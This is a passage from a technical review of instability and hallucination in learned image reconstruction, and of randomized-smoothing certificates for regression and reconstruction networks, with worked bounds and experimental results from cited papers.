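Antun and colleagues also ran the perturbed data through a conventional sparsity-based method, which barely reacted, and concluded that the instability came from the networks and not the inverse problem. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because TV minimisation also became less accurate when Genzel and colleagues designed perturbations specifically against it. Ell 50's failure is also unsurprising because it was trained only on ellipses, although Deep MRI preserved letters and symbols absent from its training images. Antun and colleagues consider six networks too few for a general conclusion, and say that large statistical tests might show the artefacts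 to be rare.

The sensitivity itself is not in dispute. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) still describes learned MRI reconstruction as susceptible to small perturbations that cause major distortions, and proposes a way to reduce the damage without retraining the network.

Antun and colleagues found the instability paradoxical because accurate and stable methods exist for MRI. The same fact led Genzel and colleagues to expect stable networks. In the experiments, networks that were very stable in one of the first two tests tended to do badly in the other, which points towards an explanation. Deep MRI, for example, kept every added detail but was highly unstable under tiny perturbations.

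### Two images that the scanner can barely tell apart

The explanation comes from Gottschling and colleagues, whose paper on the kernel first appeared in 2020 and reached its final form in *SIAM Review* in 2025. Take two images x and x′, and suppose that a method f recovers each from its exact measurements with an error of at most η. One can travel from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions, so the triangle inequality gives

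‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖.

The outer terms on the right are at most η each. The middle term is at most L‖A(x − x′)‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Rearranging gives

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ‖A(x − x′)‖.

Suppose that the two images are 10 apart, their measurements are 0.1 apart, and the method recovers both images to within 0.5. The outputs are then at least 10 − 1 = 9 apart, so L is at least 9/0.1 = 90. Changing one image's measurements into the other's takes a perturbation of size 0.1 and moves the output by at least 9. Gottschling and colleagues state a coarser bound, with η in the denominator, for images whose measurements differ by at most η. It gives 18 in this example.

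If x − x′ lies exactly in the kernel, the denominator is zero and no function can recover both images accurately, however steep it is. Just outside the kernel, recovery is possible, but the steepness it requires has no upper limit.

The inequality also accounts for perturbations of the image, such as those that Antun and colleagues used. With a suitably scaled partial Fourier transform, any measurement change of size 0.1 can come from an image change of the same size. Some image change r of that size therefore gives x + r the same measurements as x′, although x + r is almost indistinguishable from x and x′ is 10 away from x. A network that recovers x′ well must then return something close to x′ for x + r, so an almost invisible perturbation of x causes a large error.

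This view explains the plausible but false reconstructions better than the unrecognisable ones. Deep MRI's output under the strongest perturbation resembled no real image, so it was not a correct reconstruction of some other patient. The inequality gives only a minimum steepness, and a badly trained network can be much steeper than accuracy requires.

### False details and missing details

A method can have a small Lipschitz constant and still fail. Suppose f recovers x′ to within 0.5 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The measurements of x are 0.1 away from those of x′, so the reconstruction of x lies within 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 of x′, and therefore at least 9.3 from x.

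If x′ shows a tumour and x is the same anatomy without it, a healthy patient's scan will show a tumour. Researchers call such a realistic but false detail a hallucination. If x′ is the healthy image instead, by the same calculation a real tumour disappears from the scan. A method that recovers both images avoids these mistakes on exact data, but a perturbation of size 0.1 can then add or erase the tumour.

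Gottschling and colleagues prove general versions of both results. A method that is too accurate on a single image can transfer details from it to another image, and a method that is too accurate on two or more images can hallucinate or be unstable. The invented ellipses in Genzel and colleagues' experiments fit this account.

False details also seem to occur in clinical use, where no attacker is present. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for lesions, but other scans showed no lesions there. The evaluation compared faster scans with the product to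 standard scans without it, so the figures do not separate the effect of the network from that of the missing data.

### How often random noise does the damage

Neural networks are continuous functions, so if the perturbation that turns the measurements of x into those of x′ moves the output by 9, every perturbation sufficiently close to it moves the output by at least 8. These perturbations fill a ball, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of landing in any ball.

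For general noise, Gottschling and colleagues prove only that the chance of a damaging perturbation is above zero, and such a chance can be negligible. With 1,000 measurements, a ball whose radius is half the typical length of the noise contains fewer than one in 10⁸³ noise draws. Damaging perturbations may fill a much larger region than one ball, but the argument from continuity does not show that they do.

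Hallucinations can be far more common. Suppose that the noise in every measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a method returns a picture within 0.5 of x′ for 99 per cent of noisy scans of x′. The measurements of x are only one standard deviation from those of x′, so noisy scans of the two images overlap heavily. The method's accuracy on x′ therefore forces it to return a picture within 0.5 of x′, and so at least 9.5 from x, for at least 90 per cent of noisy scans of x. (A standard Gaussian variable is below 2.33 with probability 99 per cent, and below 2.33 − 1 with probability just over 90 per cent.)

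Gottschling and colleagues conclude that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare. The overlap calculation supports this for pairs of images whose measurements differ by no more than the noise. If they differ by more, the chance of damage depends on the shape of the network's unstable region and may be very small.

### What accuracy costs

The inequality also gives a minimum error for a stable method. In the running example, a method with L = 50 must be wrong by at least 2.5 on one of the two images, and a method with L = 10 must be wrong by at least 4.5. This accuracy-stability trade-off applies to TV minimisation as much as to a network.

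Gottschling and colleagues prove "no free lunch" theorems, meaning that no method can escape the trade-off through clever design. They also show that the best compromise is generally difficult to find, and that for certain problems it may be impossible to construct an optimal reconstruction method. One reason for the difficulty is that accuracy requires a different steepness for every pair of images, so a single limit on L for the whole network would blur details that the scanner records well in order to protect others that it hardly records.

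Standard training can make a network less stable because it minimises error on the training images without penalising steepness. If the training set contains x and x′ with exact measurements, the network can reach the lowest possible training loss only by separating them, however unstable that makes it.

Iagaru and colleagues turn the argument into quantities that one can estimate from data. They start with a set of plausible images and a maximum length for the noise. For given measurements y, the feasible set contains every plausible image that could have produced y with noise below that length. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. If noise of length 0.06 can occur in the running example, then measurements halfway between Ax and Ax′ could come from either image. The feasible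 set for those measurements has a diameter of at least 10, so any method that returns a single image is wrong by at least 5 for one of the two.

The kernel size also limits the error of any method that always returns a plausible image whose measurements would match y up to the noise. The reconstruction and the true image then both belong to the feasible set, so the error cannot exceed the set's diameter. Any false detail must also be nearly invisible to the scanner. In a linear problem, its measurements have at most twice the length of the largest possible noise.

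This upper bound resembles a certificate of correctness, but it is hard to apply. To estimate the diameter, Iagaru and colleagues take a finite collection of images, select those that agree with y up to the noise, and find the two that are furthest apart. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows. With too few images, the estimate is too small, and a user would wrongly believe that large false details were impossible.

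### When the measurements keep images apart

The lower bound on L applies when the method recovers, to within η, two images that differ by more than 2η but that A maps to nearly the same data. It holds regardless of the network's architecture or training. But if no such pair exists among the images of interest, the bound gives no reason to expect instability.

A large kernel does not by itself produce such pairs. In MRI, brightening a single pixel changes every spatial frequency by the same amount, so a scanner that records a quarter of the frequencies registers a quarter of the change's energy, or half its length. If two images differ by 10 at a single pixel, their measurements differ by 5, and recovering both images to within 0.5 requires a Lipschitz constant of only 9/5 = 1.8. The scanner misses patterns made up mainly of the frequencies it skips, such as certain fine stripes. Whether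 two plausible images can give nearly the same measurements depends on whether differences in anatomy or disease ever produce such patterns.

More generally, suppose that there is a number c > 0 such that

‖A(x − x′)‖ ≥ c‖x − x′‖

for all images of interest. The lower bound on L then never exceeds 1/c. The theorems for sparse methods rely on conditions of this kind, which hold for images with few jumps and a suitable A. Such methods can be both accurate and stable on these images. On images outside the class, they lose accuracy, as TV minimisation did on handwritten digits.

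Nobody has verified such a condition for all knees or brains, because nobody has an exact description of the set of possible ones. Ruling out the bad pairs therefore requires an assumption about that set, while anyone who wants to show that these pairs matter has to produce examples of them.

### Denoisers, where nothing is hidden

In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged, so c = 1 and the lower bound on L is always below 1. Kernel theory therefore gives no reason to expect a denoiser to be unstable. Yet Jain, Shao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial attacks for machine learning denoisers and how to resist them* that some noise patterns make a learned denoiser increase the noise instead of reducing it.

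According to Jain and colleagues, neither adversarial retraining nor classical filtering removes the problem. They propose fitting a polynomial to the harmful noise and subtracting it before denoising.

The existence of such patterns is a modest result unless one also knows how much the noise grows, because a denoiser can increase the noise in an image and still be stable. The linear denoiser of Krainovic and colleagues multiplies the part of the input inside the image subspace by 0.909. It therefore adds a 9 per cent error to a clean image and increases the error for any sufficiently weak noise. Yet its Lipschitz constant is 0.909, so two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs.

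### A network that averages

Defenders of learned reconstruction can accept the inequality but deny that a well-trained network meets its conditions. Such a network would not reconstruct differences between images when those differences lie in the kernel and so leave the measurements unchanged. Adding noise during training encourages this behaviour, and the running example shows how.

Suppose that x and x′ are equally common and that training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every measurement. The function with the smallest average squared error then returns a weighted average of the two images, weighting each by its probability given the noisy data. If the images are 10 apart and their measurements are 0.1 apart, the function's error on exact measurements of either image is 5(1 − tanh(0.0025/σ²)), and its greatest steepness between the two measurements is 0.25/σ².

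| Noise in training, σ | Error on exact measurements | Greatest steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Below 0.001 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.25 |

With little noise, the best function separates the images and is extremely steep. With a lot of noise, it is very stable and returns nearly the same picture for both, halfway between them. This agrees with reports that jittering removes instability, and with the smoother images Krainovic and colleagues obtained from it. In this example, stability comes entirely from giving up accuracy on details that the noise would hide.

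The inequality limits the best possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but real methods may be far from that limit. On handwritten digits, ItNet was both more accurate and more robust than TV minimisation. The inequality allows this because TV minimisation was far from the best possible trade-off for digits.

Iagaru and colleagues object that jittering does not protect against hallucinations. They prove that if a method always returns plausible images and barely reacts to noise, it must give almost the same realistic picture for every image in a feasible set, and that picture is wrong for some of them. They accept that training with noise may avoid hallucinations by lowering accuracy, as the halfway picture does. A faint, half-strength tumour is at least a visible sign of doubt. Generative models, trained to produce realistic pictures, are more likely to show a definite tumour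 or none. With these models, the doubt is visible only if they return several pictures that differ enough to include both possibilities.

The average also depends on how often each image occurs in training. If only one training image in a thousand shows the tumour, the function trained with σ = 1 returns a picture about 0.01 away from the healthy image and 9.99 away from the image with the tumour. Its output hardly changes under any small perturbation, but it misses the tumour every time.

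## The view that only a proof counts: certificates from random sampling

With only two possible images, one can write down the best function and calculate how steep it is. Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, and testing the network against some kinds of noise and attacks does not limit how it could behave under others. Some researchers therefore accept only a proof. Kumar and Goldstein point out that stronger attacks have often broken defences that had looked sound, but a proved guarantee holds however much attacks improve. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) make the same case for networks that find objects in photographs. Adversarial training helps these networks, but it could fail against a more sophisticated attacker.

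Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed model by summarising a base model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. It has become the leading way to prove robustness for large networks. The proof uses only these outputs and the known distribution of the noise, so the network can have any size or design. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed model, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

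### What Gaussian noise guarantees

Let w be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value, and take any event that depends only on the noisy input x + w. The event might be that the network's output lies within a certain distance of a given picture. If it has probability p at x, then at every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

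The bound holds because the noisy inputs around x and those around x′ form two overlapping clouds. Moving the centre from x to x′ lowers the event's probability most if the event consists of inputs that are more likely in the first cloud than in the second by the largest factor. That factor depends only on how far an input lies in the direction from x to x′, so the worst event is everything on one side of a plane. The plane is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x and Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ from x′.

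An event with probability 0.99 thus keeps a probability of at least 0.91 after a move of σ and at least 0.63 after a move of 2σ. The argument about hallucinations also used the first of these bounds. There, the overlap between noisy scans forced a false reconstruction, and here the same overlap provides the guarantee.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight guarantee of this kind, for classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. "Tight" means that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on their steepness, expresses the same result as a Lipschitz constant, with Φ⁻¹ of the event's probability changing by at most 1/σ per unit of input. The base model only has to be measurable, a technical condition that any practical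 network meets.

A majority vote does not work when the outputs are images, because no two noisy copies of the input are likely to produce exactly the same image. Dense regression needs another way to summarize the outputs, and that choice largely determines how useful the certificate is.

### The mean

The simplest summary is the mean, g(x) = E f(x + w). Suppose that every output pixel lies between 0 and 1. When the input moves from x to x′, a distance ε, the mean of a pixel changes only because the noise now favours different inputs. The mean rises the most if the network returns 1 for all inputs that are likelier under the noise around x′, and 0 for all others. The inputs that are likelier around x′ lie beyond the plane halfway between x and x′. Noise around x′ lands there with probability Φ(ε/2σ), and noise around x with probability 1 − Φ(ε/2σ). The mean of one pixel can therefore change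 by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, and for an output with N pixels

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ √N · (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

Kumar and Goldstein use an equivalent bound as a baseline. At ε = 2σ it is 19.04 for MNIST digits, which have 28 × 28 pixels, and 37.69 for the 32 × 32 colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Two MNIST images can differ by at most 28 and two CIFAR-10 images by at most 55.4, so the bound allows 68 per cent of the largest possible change. It is the same for every network and every input, even if the network hardly reacts to noise. A tighter bound would need more information, because one network reaches this bound by returning a black picture on one side of the halfway plane and a white picture on the other.

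Chiang and colleagues give a version for a single output between l and u that takes the value of the mean into account:

l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x′) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ), where m = (g(x) − l)/(u − l).

Suppose that a depth network can return anything from 0 to 100 metres and that its mean at some pixel is 10 metres. For ε = σ, the formula guarantees only that the mean stays between 1.1 and 38.9 metres. The range is this wide because a mean of 10 could come from a network that returned 100 metres for a tenth of the noisy copies and 0 for the rest, and a perturbation could raise that tenth to 39 per cent. The formula has to cover this case even if the actual network returned nearly 10 metres for every copy. If the output has no upper and lower limits, the mean has no guarantee.

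### The median

Rare extreme outputs hardly affect the median, so Chiang and colleagues use it in place of the mean. If 15.9 per cent of the noisy outputs at x fall below a value a, a perturbation of size σ can raise that share to at most Φ(−1 + 1) = 50 per cent, since Φ⁻¹(0.159) = −1. The median at x′ therefore cannot fall below a. By the same argument, it cannot rise above the 84.1st percentile of the outputs at x. For a perturbation of size ε, the median stays between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x. These are the 30.9th and 69.1st for ε = σ/2, and the 2.3rd and 97.7th for ε = 2σ.

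If the 15.9th and 84.1th percentiles in the depth example are 9.8 and 10.3 metres, the median is guaranteed to stay in that interval. The guarantee is the same even if the network returns 100 metres for one noisy copy in a thousand. The interval narrows as the noisy outputs agree more closely, and computing it doesn't require knowing the limits of the output in advance.

Chiang and colleagues applied this to three widely used object detectors, YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, without retraining them. They computed an interval for each of the four coordinates of the box that a detector draws around an object. Trying all 16 combinations of the intervals' end points gives the smallest possible overlap with the correct box. They also placed a denoiser in front of the detector. The bound still applies because it holds for any function of the noisy input, and removing most of the noise first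 makes the detector's outputs agree more closely across noisy samples.

The same method gives an interval for each pixel of a picture, but the picture formed by the pixelwise medians may not be sensible. Suppose noise makes a reconstruction network draw a thin bright line in a slightly different place each time. If three outputs have the line in three separate places, every pixel is dark in at least two of them, so the median picture has no line. The mean would show three faint lines. Certificates for individual pixels exist for segmentation and, in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier. These certificates treat each pixel as having a label.

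### The centre of the smallest ball

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing treats the whole output as one object. The user chooses a distance function d for comparing outputs, and the smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball under d that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input. If the output is a single number and d is the ordinary distance, this is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains at least half of those outputs.

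To certify the result at x, one needs a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the smoothed output f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every x′ within the perturbation budget ε₁. It then follows that

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The proof compares two balls at the perturbed input x′. The ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs there, by the choice of R. The ball around f̄(x′) is by definition the smallest that contains at least half of them, so its radius is at most R. Together the two shares exceed 100 per cent, so the balls have some output y in common. Since y is within R of both centres, the triangle inequality puts the centres at most 2R apart.

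With the Gaussian bound, we can find R from the outputs at x alone. For a ball to be sure of holding more than half of the outputs after any perturbation of size ε₁, it must hold more than a fraction Φ(ε₁/σ) of them at x. For ε₁ = σ, this fraction is 84.1 per cent.

The distance d does not have to be a metric. Two different pictures may have distance zero, as they can under total variation distance. The triangle inequality may also hold only up to a constant factor, but this makes the certificate larger.

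### Finding the ball by sampling

Nobody can examine all noisy outputs, so the method works with samples. Kumar and Goldstein's procedure has two stages, and the first computes the output:

1. Run the network on n noisy copies of the input.
2. For each of the n outputs, find its median distance to all n, and choose the output for which this median is smallest.
3. Run the network on n fresh noisy copies, and check that the ball around the chosen output still holds about half of the new outputs. If it does not, return no answer.

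The second stage computes the certificate:

4. Run the network on m more noisy copies and record how far each output is from the chosen one.
5. Sort these distances and read off the one at a high quantile q. This is the estimate of R.
6. Report ε₂ = 3R as the certified output change.

The factor is 3 rather than 2 because finding the smallest ball exactly can be computationally infeasible, so Step 2 uses an actual output as the center. If the smallest ball has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them covers the rest. The ball around the chosen output therefore has at most twice the optimal radius, and the sum R + R in the proof becomes R + 2R.

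For LPIPS, a perceptual distance, the factor rises to 10. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their features. Because (a + b)² can be as large as 2a² + 2b², squared differences satisfy the triangle inequality only with an extra factor of 2. The chosen output may therefore need a radius of 4R, and the certificate becomes 2(R + 4R) = 10R.

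The quantile q allows for sampling error twice. A margin Δ covers errors in choosing the centre and changes the required share from Φ(ε₁/σ) to

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε₁/σ).

A second margin, √(ln(1/α₂)/2m), covers errors in estimating the distances, where α₂ is the permitted probability of such an error. With Kumar and Goldstein's settings of Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005, the formulas give these values:

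| Perturbation budget | p | q with m = 10,000 | q with m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ = σ | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| ε₁ = 2σ | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| ε₁ = 3σ | 0.999 | above 1 | above 1 |

At ε₁ = 2σ with 10,000 samples, R is roughly the fifth-largest of the distances, so a few bad outputs can make the certificate useless. At 3σ, the procedure fails even with a million samples. A larger budget therefore requires stronger noise, which spreads the outputs further apart.

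For large pictures, step 2 takes a lot of time and memory. With 10,000 outputs, it has to keep them all in memory and compute about 50 million distances between them. Kumar and Goldstein's version for large outputs draws about 30 candidate centres and compares only those with the other samples. Each candidate has at least an even chance of lying in the best ball, so the chance that all 30 miss it is below one in a billion.

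In the experiments, the certificate held with 99 per cent probability. The uncertainty comes from the random samples, not from any assumption about the attacker. But the proof covers one perturbed input at a time, with fresh noise drawn for each. For every perturbed input an attacker submits, there is a new chance of up to 0.5 per cent that the sampling goes wrong.

### From face boxes to small images

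Kumar and Goldstein certified 50 random test examples in each experiment and reported the median. Each example took one to three minutes on a single graphics card. Unless stated otherwise, they used 10,000 samples to compute the output and a million for the certificate, and trained the base models on inputs with the same amount of noise.

The clearest result comes from running a ready-made face detector, MTCNN, on photographs of celebrities, with 5,000 samples for the output and 10,000 for the certificate. The distance between two boxes was one minus their overlap, where overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover. For budgets up to 0.5 and ε₁ = 2σ, the certified distance stayed below 0.2, so the box for an attacked photograph must overlap with the original box by at least 80 per cent. Such a certificate requires an extremely steady detector. If MTCNN had failed to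 find the face in only ten of the 10,000 noisy copies, R would have been 1 and the certificate would have guaranteed nothing.

The second experiment used BigGAN, a network that generates photographs of 128 × 128 pixels from 128 numbers. The attacker perturbs these numbers, and LPIPS measures the change in the picture. With 2,000 and 10,000 samples, Kumar and Goldstein certified budgets from 0.01 to 0.05. The certified distance grew faster with the budget than in the other experiments. They attribute this to the factor of 10.

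The remaining experiments come closest to the inverse problems of earlier sections. One network compressed MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and restored them. Another reconstructed the images from 256 random linear measurements, about a third of MNIST's 784 pixel values or a twelfth of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values. For reconstruction, the attacker perturbed the measurements. The budgets ran from 0.2 to 1.0. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 can change one pixel from black to white or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Kumar and Goldstein measured the output change by total variation distance, which can reach 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10.

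They repeated the experiments with the ℓ2 distance to compare center smoothing with the bound for the mean. Center smoothing's certificates were smaller than that bound at every budget, below 19.04 for MNIST and below 37.69 for CIFAR-10. These values are easy to stay below, because an ℓ2 change of 19.04 is as large as changing every pixel of a digit by 68 per cent of its range. In all of the experiments, the smoothed output was much closer to the base model's output than the certified distance. Smoothing therefore did little harm to the output, but this does not show whether an attack could move the smoothed output as far as the certificate allows.

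A calculation with the linear denoiser of Krainovic and colleagues, which shrinks the part of the input inside a d-dimensional subspace by α and removes the rest, suggests that the certificate can be far too large. Under noise, the denoiser's outputs lie at a distance R of about ασ√d from their centre, so the certificate 2R is about 2ασ√d. But a perturbation of size 2σ moves the output by at most 2ασ. The certificate therefore exceeds the true worst case by a factor of about √d, or 100 for a subspace of 10,000 dimensions, even before sampling raises it from 2R to 3R. The gap arises because the size of the ball reflects noise moving the output in all d directions at once, while a perturbation moves it in only one.

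*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) notes that center smoothing works with any noise distribution, not just Gaussian, that has a proven bound on how far probabilities can change. It suggests using such a bound to protect image reconstruction against attackers who control one patch of the input. A newer approach, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), certifies the features that a network computes from an image.

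### Certificates for a single number

Center smoothing uses only whether each noisy output falls inside a ball. The first certificates for ordinary regression discard just as much. In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) call a regression network robust if, for every perturbed input within the budget, each of its outputs lies in an accepted range with at least a chosen probability P. Suppose that output i of the base model lies in its range for a share pᵢ of the noisy copies at x. The base model, run on one noisy copy, is then robust up to the radius

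min over i of σ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If σ = 0.1, the smallest pᵢ is 0.977, and the user requires P = 0.9, then the radius is 0.1 × (2.00 − 1.28) = 0.072.

This definition allows several outputs but applies to each one separately. With P = 0.9 and depth maps of 307,200 pixels, every map could have about 30,000 wrong pixels, or one map in ten could be completely wrong. RS-Reg also provides a certificate for the mean of many noisy outputs if the outputs are bounded.

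Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) replace the mean with a trimmed mean in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. Their method sorts the noisy outputs, drops the lowest and the highest fraction α, and averages the rest. The trimmed mean equals the ordinary mean when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches one half, so the user can choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness. They tested the method on networks that work out a camera's position from a photograph.

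Zhang and Frank go beyond counting. They use the variance C of the noisy outputs, which shows how far the outputs scatter and not just how many leave a range. Their smoothed model is the mean g. For an output tolerance τ, it has the certified radius

R = σ√(log(1 + τ²/C)),

with the natural logarithm. One can derive the formula by writing the change in the mean as an average over the noise around the original input. Each noisy output contributes its deviation from the mean, multiplied by r − 1, where r is the density of the shifted noise at that point divided by the density of the original noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the standard deviation of the outputs, √C, times the standard deviation of r, which is √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1) for a shift of size R. Setting the product equal to τ gives the formula.

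The radius is 0.83σ if the outputs' standard deviation equals the tolerance, and 2.15σ if it is a tenth of the tolerance. Unlike the bound for the mean, the formula gives a larger radius when the network's outputs vary less, and it does not require the output to be bounded. However, reducing the standard deviation tenfold increases the radius less than threefold.

Zhang and Frank obtain most of their improvement by also estimating ‖G‖, the length of the gradient of the smoothed model. With it, the largest possible change for a perturbation of size R is

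√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖.

The scatter now has two parts. The first, σ²‖G‖², comes from a steady slope, which can add at most R‖G‖ to the change. The second could come from any kind of irregular behaviour, so the bound allows for the largest change that such behaviour could cause. If the network is linear, the second part is zero and the bound is exactly R‖G‖, the true worst case. A certificate based on the size of a ball is never this tight when the output has many dimensions.

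Using the gradient helps most when the perturbation is small compared with the noise. Suppose a network's output has a standard deviation of 5 degrees under the noise, of which the slope accounts for σ‖G‖ = 1 degree. For a perturbation of size 0.2σ, the variance alone limits the change to 1.01 degrees, and adding the gradient lowers the limit to 0.34 degrees. For a perturbation of size σ, the limits are 6.6 and 5.2 degrees.

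Zhang and Frank tested two tasks on 100 images each. One network estimated the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and the other estimated a person's age from a 64 × 64 pixel photograph. Every method used a confidence level or acceptance probability of 90 per cent and the noise level that gave it the largest average radius. In these experiments, Zhang and Frank's certificates also used the mean and the known limits of the output.

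| Average certified radius | Rotation, tolerance 10 degrees | Age, tolerance 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Zhang and Frank, without gradient | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| Zhang and Frank, with gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

For age, α-smoothing gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 photographs. The rotation results cover correctness as well as stability. The gradient version returned an angle within 10 degrees of the truth and certified a radius of at least 0.15 for 95 per cent of the digits, while α-smoothing did both for 39 per cent.

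Zhang and Frank then attacked their own certificates with projected gradient descent. For the 82 digits where the attack reached the tolerance, it needed a perturbation averaging 3.4 times the certified radius. For two of them, it succeeded inside the certified radius, which a proved bound would rule out. One of these perturbations was only 0.39 times the radius. The failures arise because the formula is exact only for the true variance and gradient, and the method estimates both from samples. Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals are valid in the limit of infinitely many samples, but only approximately valid for a finite number. They regard two failures in 100 as consistent with their 95 per cent intervals. A foolproof guarantee would need a far lower failure rate and intervals valid for the number of samples actually drawn.

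### Moving the noise inside the network

Adding noise to the input can also spoil the task itself. When a network rates the quality of a photograph, for example, the noise can hide the fine texture and compression faults that the network is supposed to judge. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) therefore adds noise to the network's features instead. It computes 512 features from the clean photograph, makes 2,000 noisy copies of them, and returns the median of the resulting scores, so the slow first part of the network runs only once. The scores agreed better with human ratings than those of earlier certified methods, by up to 30.9 per cent.

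The median bound then holds for changes in the features, but a guarantee for the photograph also needs a limit on how much changing the photograph can change its features. Shumitskaya and colleagues compute this limit from the network's derivative at the given photograph, treating the network as linear nearby. Since the network may not be linear there, their input radius is an approximation, not a strict guarantee. Where the derivative is close to zero, the formula would give an enormous radius, so the method returns no radius.

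MRI reconstruction raises a similar problem. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from MoDL, a reconstruction network that alternates eight times between a learned denoiser and a correction step that fits the image to the measurements. SMUG smooths only the denoiser. In each of the eight rounds, it makes several noisy copies of the current image, denoises each one, averages the results and then applies the correction step once. Liang and colleagues found the more straightforward method ineffective, which is to add noise to the measurements, run the whole network on each noisy copy and average the resulting images.

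SMUG trains its denoiser first on its own and then as part of the full network. The second stage adds a penalty when the denoiser's output for a noisy intermediate image differs from its output for the true image. Averaging the denoised copies blurs fine structure, so a variant called Weighted SMUG learns to give more weight to the copies that the denoiser has restored well.

They also applied the method to E2E-VarNet, another network of alternating steps. The table gives the average quality of 64 reconstructions in decibels, where a gain of 3 decibels means half the squared error.

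| Method | No noise | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| Smoothing the whole network | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 |
| SMUG | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 |
| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 |

The attack lowered the unsmoothed network's image quality by about 9 decibels. Smoothing the whole network recovered 0.8 decibels, while Weighted SMUG recovered 4.5 with almost no loss on clean data. In tests with MoDL on brain scans, adversarial training did about as well as SMUG under attack but lost clearly more quality when there was no attack. SMUG took only about 25 seconds per scan, and quality stopped improving beyond 10 to 12 noisy copies.

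Ten copies are far too few for a certificate like Kumar and Goldstein's, and Liang and colleagues do not compute one for individual scans, so their figures measure empirical robustness. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) also uses smoothing without a certificate, with 20 copies. On recordings of German roundabouts, an attack raised one network's average error in predicting a car's path from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing during both training and use reduced the error under attack to 0.49 metres, but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.38 metres.

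Liang and colleagues do prove a theorem about SMUG. It assumes that the denoiser's output has a bounded length and that the averages over the noise are exact. After n rounds, a change δ in the measurements then moves the picture by at most Cₙ‖δ‖₂, where

Cₙ = α‖A‖(1 − κⁿ)/(1 − κ) + ‖A‖κⁿ and κ = Mα/(σ√(2π)).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the measurement operator A can stretch an image, M is twice the maximum length of the denoiser's output, and α is the largest factor by which the correction step can stretch its input. If A has a nontrivial kernel, α equals 1. The quantity κ limits how much one smoothed round can enlarge an error. If κ is below 1, the total error stays bounded however many rounds are run, but if κ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

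The theorem is informative only if the noise is very large. A picture of 320 × 320 pixels with a typical pixel value of 0.1 has a length of 32, so M is at least 64. For κ to fall below 1, σ has to exceed 25.5, which is 255 times the typical pixel value. That much noise hides almost all of the picture, so the denoiser's average output is nearly the same for every patient. The guarantee is then similar to one for a method that ignores the measurements, although the correction step still uses them. With σ = 0.01, the value that Liang and colleagues give for smoothing the whole network, κ would be about 2,550, and the theorem would allow eight rounds to enlarge a perturbation by a factor of about 10²⁷.

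## Guarantees from the network itself: Lipschitz bounds and formal verification

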